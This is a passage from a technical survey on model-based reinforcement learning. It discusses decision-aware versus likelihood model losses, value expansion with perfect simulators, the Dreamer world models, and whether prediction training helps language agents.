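Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, start from the gap between the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and an expert policy $\pi^*$. They use costs, so lower is better. Let $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ be the learned policy's expected future costs in the model, and let $s'$ and $\hat s$ be the real and predicted next states. Then

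$$\begin{aligned}(1-\gamma)\left[J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\right]=\ &\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\hat V(s)-\hat Q(s,a)\right]\\&+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\hat V(s')-\hat V(\hat s)\right]\\&+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\hat V(\hat s)-\hat V(s')\right]\end{aligned}$$

The subscripts show whose real states and actions each average covers. The first term is how much worse it is, in the model, to follow the learned policy than to take the expert's action. The second is how much the model underestimates costs where the learned policy goes, and the third is how much it overestimates them where the expert goes.

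Consider a single choice between two routes, without discounting:

| | Real cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, chosen by the learned policy | 10 | 3 |
| Main road, chosen by the expert | 4 | 5 |

The first term is 3 − 5 = −2, because the shortcut looks better in the model. The second is 10 − 3 = 7 and the third is 5 − 4 = 1. The three terms add up to the real gap of 6.

The planner would choose the main road if the model predicted a cost of 12 for the shortcut, or a cost of 2 for the main road. The first error is pessimistic about the learned policy's route, and the second is optimistic about the expert's. Errors in these directions make the second and third terms smaller, so the decomposition favours optimism on the expert's data and pessimism wherever else the learned policy goes. If both policies visit the same states and actions, the two terms cancel.

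Wei and colleagues present this combination as the model objective of LAMPS, Vemula and colleagues' algorithm, but LAMPS trains its model by ordinary maximum likelihood. A second algorithm, LAMPS-MM, minimises the absolute difference in value between real and predicted next states, which penalises both optimism and pessimism. RAMBO, the offline method with an adversarial model, is closer to the pessimistic half of the combination.

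LAMPS changes how the policy is trained. The older decomposition behind Ross and Bagnell's bound requires a policy that is nearly optimal in the model, and the computation needed to find one can grow exponentially with the horizon. In the new decomposition, the policy only has to choose well at states the expert visits. LAMPS approximates those states with an exploration distribution, such as recorded demonstrations, and the computation then grows only polynomially.

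Vemula and colleagues compared LAMPS on four simulated robots with a version of MBPO given the same exploration data for its model. LAMPS found better policies with less real experience, most clearly on the humanoid, and MBPO did not overtake it even with twice the computation. LAMPS also did much better in a large maze with sparse rewards, where training from the recorded states helped the agent find the goal and gave it less opportunity to exploit the model in other states.

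These results show that it matters where the policy trains, but they don't show that training the model on a shared objective helps. The evidence for a shared objective comes from LAMPS-MM on two small problems. In the first problem, the agent had to choose between a model that was right only at the one decision that mattered and a model that was right everywhere else. Likelihood training settled on the second model, while LAMPS-MM chose the first more often. In the second problem, the real dynamics changed over time, but the agent had to approximate them with a fixed linear model, and the task penalized only the final state and the control effort. LAMPS-MM reached the expert's performance much sooner.

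Vemula and colleagues warn that LAMPS-MM is hard to apply to large problems because its loss requires an accurate estimate of the current policy's value in the model. LAMPS also depends heavily on its exploration data, because the expert's mismatch factor from Ross and Bagnell's bound now multiplies the policy's error as well as the model's.

### Extra estimators and models that are hard to inspect

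Joint training adds components that can fail. MnM's classifier needed a large network, softened labels and added noise. Eysenbach and colleagues also left the value term out of the model's loss for the first 200,000 training batches, because early value estimates are poor. On a drawer-opening task, the model failed to converge in two of five runs, though in the other three it predicted much better than a model trained by maximum likelihood. Their robot experiments used single-step simulated rollouts, and longer rollouts lowered performance on the drawer-opening task. MnM-approx has therefore not been shown to cope with compounding error.

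The test suites are also small. MnM-approx's published comparisons with MBPO cover seven robot tasks. Apart from a two-state problem, OMD's main tests are on cartpole and half-cheetah. OMD's clearest gains come when the researchers deliberately make the model too small or add distracting noise.

A jointly trained model can also mislead people who inspect it. In MnM's model of a robot arm pushing a puck, the puck starts moving towards the arm before the arm touches it. That may help the policy find the puck, but an engineer who used the model to check whether a plan was physically possible would get the wrong answer. OMD's cartpole model, with its constant velocity, would mislead the engineer too. An optimistic model can sometimes still be reused, since MnM's grid-world model helped with a similar new goal and did no harm on two others.

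One compromise keeps the model as a predictor of states. Wei and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Bansal and colleagues that uses implicit differentiation only to learn how much each kind of prediction error should count. The method then trains the model on ordinary prediction, with the errors weighted accordingly.

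## When is ordinary prediction training good enough?

Ordinary prediction training is good enough when the network is large enough to predict what matters for the task and the data cover the states the policy will visit. Many standard benchmarks come close to meeting both conditions, and on several of them even a perfect model or a decision-aware loss has improved performance little. The Dreamer agents, which are among the strongest, train their models mainly to predict or reconstruct observations, although rewards also shape these models.

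### The Bayesian argument for one-step data

In theory, one-step transitions contain everything an agent can learn about the dynamics of its environment. Suppose the agent starts with a set of candidate models μ and a probability β(μ) for each, which together form its *belief*. When action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\beta'(\mu)\propto\beta(\mu)\,P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)$$

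The update uses only the probability that each candidate model gave to this one transition. Longer sequences add no information beyond their individual transitions, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of its one-step probabilities. The update doesn't use values either. In a problem with finitely many states, the agent could discard its trajectories and keep only a count of how often each action led from each state to each next state.

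*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) explains that the best policy can depend on the current state and the belief alone, because together they summarise the whole history. Wei and colleagues therefore describe learning from one-step transitions as theoretically optimal for both the model and the policy, citing the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* by Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015).

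But this only works if the agent keeps its whole belief about which models could be right, and most agents keep only one best-fitting model or a handful. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route worth 5 or a shortcut. Its data give a 60% chance that the shortcut is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. A robot that keeps only the likelier model takes the shortcut and earns −2 on average. A robot that keeps both models takes the safe route if it has only one trip. If it has ten trips, and one attempt reveals which model is right, it should try the shortcut first. That earns 70 on average, against 50 for always taking the safe route. A robot that uses a single averaged model, in which the shortcut is worth −2, would correctly take the safe route on a single trip, but it would never try the shortcut even if it had ten.

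Keeping track of the belief usually takes too much computation. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) calls exact Bayesian reinforcement learning computationally intractable. With 10 states and 2 actions, each step has 20 possible combinations of action and next state, so there are about 10 trillion possible histories 10 steps ahead. An ordinary planner can merge all histories that end in the same state, but a Bayesian planner can merge them only if they also lead to the same belief. The 2012 paper proposes a search that samples possible futures and saves time by not updating the belief within each one. With unlimited samples it converges to the best policy, and it worked on a problem with infinitely many states. For a large neural network, though, even representing the belief exactly is impractical. PETS uses five networks as a rough substitute,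 and its planner doesn't consider what could be learned from an action.

The argument also assumes that one of the candidate models is correct and that the agent observes the full state. Somalwar and colleagues also assumed full observation when they proved that one-step training is the most efficient choice in linear systems.

### What would a perfect model be worth?

If prediction errors were the main thing holding agents back, a perfect model should help a lot. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by giving agents the simulator itself as their model. They studied value expansion, which uses short rollouts to improve the estimated value of an action. Leaving out a bonus for random behaviour, the estimate is

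$$Q^H(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^H V(s_H)$$

where the model supplies the first H rewards and the state $s_H$, and the learned value function V covers the rest. At H = 0, the agent is ordinary SAC, with no model.

They compared the simulator with a learned ensemble like MBPO's on five tasks, ranging from pendulum balancing to half-cheetah. They ran each setting nine times, with rollouts of up to 30 steps. The agent used the value estimate from each rollout either as a target for learning action values (critic expansion) or to improve the policy by differentiating through the rollout (actor expansion).

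The first few steps usually helped, but each added less than the one before, and nearly all variants peaked by H = 5. The same pattern appeared with the simulator, so compounding error can't be the cause. The 2023 paper found no clear benefit from using the simulator instead of the learned model. A longer version, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), pools the results across tasks and does find a benefit for critic expansion, where the simulator raised final performance by up to about 20%. The learned model did not improve considerably on SAC.

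With actor expansion, the perfect model (the simulator) could even be worse than the learned one. On half-cheetah, the gradients exploded from 3 steps onwards with the simulator, but only from 20 steps with the learned model. This is probably because a neural network smooths over the abrupt contact forces that make the simulator hard to differentiate through.

It is less clear why critic expansion levels off. Palenicek and colleagues found that the average estimate hardly changed with H, which suggests that the value function was already about right and left little error for longer rollouts to remove. If the value function had been off by the same amount everywhere, a perfect rollout at γ = 0.99 would have removed 5% of that error from the estimate after 5 steps and 26% after 30. The estimates also became much noisier as H grew. To test whether this noise was the cause, they used a deterministic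 policy in one experiment and averaged over up to 30 rollouts in another, but the gains still levelled off. Changing the discount factor on the pendulum made no difference either.

The same study also tested Retrace, a model-free method that builds similar estimates from recorded steps and corrects for changes in the policy. It performed about as well as critic expansion with the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster at H = 5. On four miniature Atari games, agents gained nothing from longer rollouts even with a perfect model.

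A perfect simulator makes no error in states or values. The 20% is therefore roughly the most that any loss aimed at better predictions, value-aware or not, could have added to these methods on the five control tasks. A deliberately wrong model might do better, as Eysenbach and colleagues' optimistic model did in a grid world. The result doesn't cover MBPO and other methods that train on simulated steps as if they were real. Palenicek and colleagues left these methods out because such methods obviously benefit from a perfect model, although the collapse that Sims and colleagues observed with true dynamics is an exception. The learned models in the study were already good, and a poor model could still do a lot of harm.

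### Decision-aware losses that did not win

Several groups have built decision-aware losses with sound theory behind them and found that likelihood training did as well or better. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, start from agents that improve their policy by following the gradient of the return. Such an agent needs a model only to get this gradient right, so their loss, PAML, measures the error in the gradient:

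$$\left\|\nabla_\phi J(\pi_\phi)-\nabla_\phi\hat J(\pi_\phi)\right\|_2^2$$

Here φ stands for the policy's parameters, and $J$ and $\hat J$ are the returns in the real environment and in the model. Abachi and colleagues prove that likelihood training also limits this error, but their proof relies on two successive bounds, both of which may be loose.

The first tests of PAML used problems with two or three states, where every gradient could be computed exactly. These tests limited the model's capacity by capping the size of its parameters. Under a tight cap, likelihood training led to a much larger drop in return than PAML did. Under a loose cap, the two losses performed about equally well.

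They then tested a linear control problem with quadratic costs, to which they added variables of pure noise. Likelihood training led to faster learning without the noise variables, but PAML overtook it as their number grew. The comparison may overstate PAML's advantage, because the likelihood model was trained on prediction errors along whole 200-step trajectories, and Somalwar and colleagues' results suggest that a one-step loss would have used the data better.

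On standard continuous-control tasks such as half-cheetah, PAML generally only matched likelihood training. Abachi and colleagues suggest two reasons. A neural network's capacity is hard to limit the way they limited model capacity in the small problems. The planner also used the model for only one step at a time, so a model trained by likelihood may have been accurate enough.

Lovatto and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, tried to extend IterVAML to agents that learn a policy and a value function together. They found this difficult to get working, and likelihood training often performed better with less computation. This fits what Voelcker and colleagues later argued, that value-aware losses fail where the value estimates are unreliable. More recently, Min and colleagues found no confirmed gain over squared error in 72 training runs with six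 losses.

Decision-aware losses have done best when a resource such as model capacity was scarce, as in VaGraM's results with small networks. Researchers created the scarcity on purpose in these cases, and few studies show how often it occurs in real applications. A robot with a camera in a cluttered room might well face it, since most of what the camera records is irrelevant to the task.

### How far do rewards shape the Dreamer models?

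DreamerV3, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, is the best-known agent with a model trained mainly to predict and reconstruct. An encoder turns each observation $x_t$ into a compact representation $z_t$, and a recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ of what came before. The loss at each step is

$$-\log p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\log p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)+D_t+0.1\,R_t$$

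The first term trains the model to reconstruct the observation, the second to predict the reward, and the third to predict whether the episode continues. $D_t$ trains the model to predict the next representation, and $R_t$ trains the encoder to make representations easier to predict. The policy then learns from simulated 16-step trajectories. This loss doesn't measure how good the resulting policy is, so DreamerV3 has objective mismatch in the formal sense.

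Ordinary prediction training works very well in DreamerV3. With one set of hyperparameters, the agent beat specialised methods on benchmarks covering more than 150 tasks. On 57 Atari games, it outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computation. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game did so within 100 million steps.

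However, comparisons between whole agents don't settle which loss is better. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Dreamer line with MuZero, whose model predicts only what its planner needs. Both have produced milestone systems. At the time of the DreamerV3 paper, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, held the record for agents trained on only two hours of Atari play, although it reset levels early. TD-MPC2, which predicts values, later outperformed DreamerV3 on control tasks.

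In tests of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues prevented either reward and value gradients or reconstruction gradients from shaping the model's representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. One likely reason is that an image provides thousands of numbers to predict at every step, while many tasks rarely give a reward. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) similarly describes rewards as an auxiliary signal.

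Reconstruction also has a drawback. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, the reconstruction loss forces the model's hidden state to encode all information about the observations, including irrelevant details in the image. A small network would run out of capacity encoding those details.

Dreamer 4 separates prediction from reward more strictly, in three phases:

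1. The model learns to predict video, partly without any record of the actions. It receives no rewards.
2. The same network also learns to predict the actions and rewards in the recordings for a given task, while it continues to train on video.
3. The policy improves by trial and error inside the frozen model.

Rewards can shape the network in the second phase, and Hafner and colleagues scale the losses so that none dominates. But they block the task description from feeding into the video predictions, so that only actions can directly influence what the model predicts next. In the third phase, they found that training the whole network along with the policy added only small benefits and took more computation. Dreamer 4 did substantially better than VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent for the same offline problem, while using a hundredth of the data.

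Although Dreamer 4 does not address the metric gap, its prediction training goes beyond a plain one-step loss and does a good deal to address the horizon gap. During training, every frame in the history contains a random amount of noise, and the network learns to recover the clean version. In a rollout, the agent adds a little noise to the frames the model has already generated, so that small errors in them resemble the noise in the training data. Talvitie's hallucinated replay, which trained a model on its own flawed images, had a similar purpose. Hafner and colleagues also have the network predict the clean frame itself, because the usual alternative, predicting the difference between the frame and the noise, caused subtle errors that accumulated over long videos.

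### Reusing a model when the reward changes

A model that predicts states can serve a new task, while a model fitted to one task's values may be useless for it. Take the earlier example of a position and a lamp, where the value depended only on position. Model B predicted the position well but got the lamp's brightness wrong by 3, and it had a lower value error than model A, which got the lamp right. Now suppose the task changes and the value becomes

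$$V(x,y)=10-y^2$$

where y is the lamp's brightness. Model A's squared value error is now 0 and model B's is 81. If model B trained only on the old values, nothing in its loss ever penalised errors in the lamp. With a state-predicting model and a known reward function, the planner could simply switch to the new reward.

A decision-aware model can go out of date even within a single task. When Abachi and colleagues updated the policy several times without retraining the model, PAML's advantage became less consistent, especially early in training. They explain that their model is accurate only for policies similar to the one it was trained on, and suggest starting with a loss closer to likelihood, then fine-tuning with PAML as the policy improves.

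Training a value-based model on many tasks reduces the problem, as TD-MPC2's transfer to new tasks showed. Dreamer 4 instead uses one video model for several tasks, with actions and rewards predicted separately for each.

Prediction training doesn't guarantee successful reuse either, because the old policy determines what data the agent has. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, changed a grid world after agents had learned to cross it. In one test, deadly lava became safe, which opened a shortcut. DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, never found the shortcut, although a model-free agent did. In the opposite test, harmless lava became harmful, and DreamerV2 adapted fully and faster than the model-free agent. This is probably because an agent that has learned to avoid lava never records a transition that would correct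 its model, while an agent that walks into newly harmful lava records one immediately. The results are averages over only three runs.

### Do language agents gain from learning to predict?

Developers have begun to train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after each action, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better actions. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, checked whether the resulting gains really come from prediction. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in three ways and compared each version with the untrained model:

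- *True targets*: the reward is higher the more the predicted observation resembles the real one.
- *Mismatched targets*: the reward compares the prediction with a real observation from a different moment.
- *Random rewards*: a coin flip decides the reward.

The table shows results for ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where the agent chose from a list of allowed actions. A second language model judged whether each prediction was correct.

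| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched targets made the agent's predictions much worse than before training, yet the agent still achieved 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that correct targets produced. Even random rewards produced 73% of that gain. Correct targets helped the agent succeed on the first attempt more often, but they did not increase the number of tasks it could solve when given repeated attempts.

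When the agent had to write its own actions without a list, it solved 53% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts after training on true targets, compared with 71% after mismatched targets and 74% after random rewards. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, training on true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy, from 37% to 72%, but single-attempt success rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%.

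Much of the improvement seems to come from more basic changes in behaviour. With the list of actions, the untrained agent carried out no valid action on 63% of its steps and repeated itself on a quarter of them. All three kinds of training cut failed actions to 20% or less and repetition to about 3% or less. The trained agents also compared alternative actions more often before choosing.

These agents don't plan with their predictions. The same network predicts and acts, and training it to predict is meant to improve its actions indirectly. The audit therefore has little bearing on whether a planner benefits from an accurate model. Its text experiments also used only one language model. But it shows that an agent's gains after prediction training can have other causes, so comparing the agent before and after that training isn't enough to attribute them to prediction.
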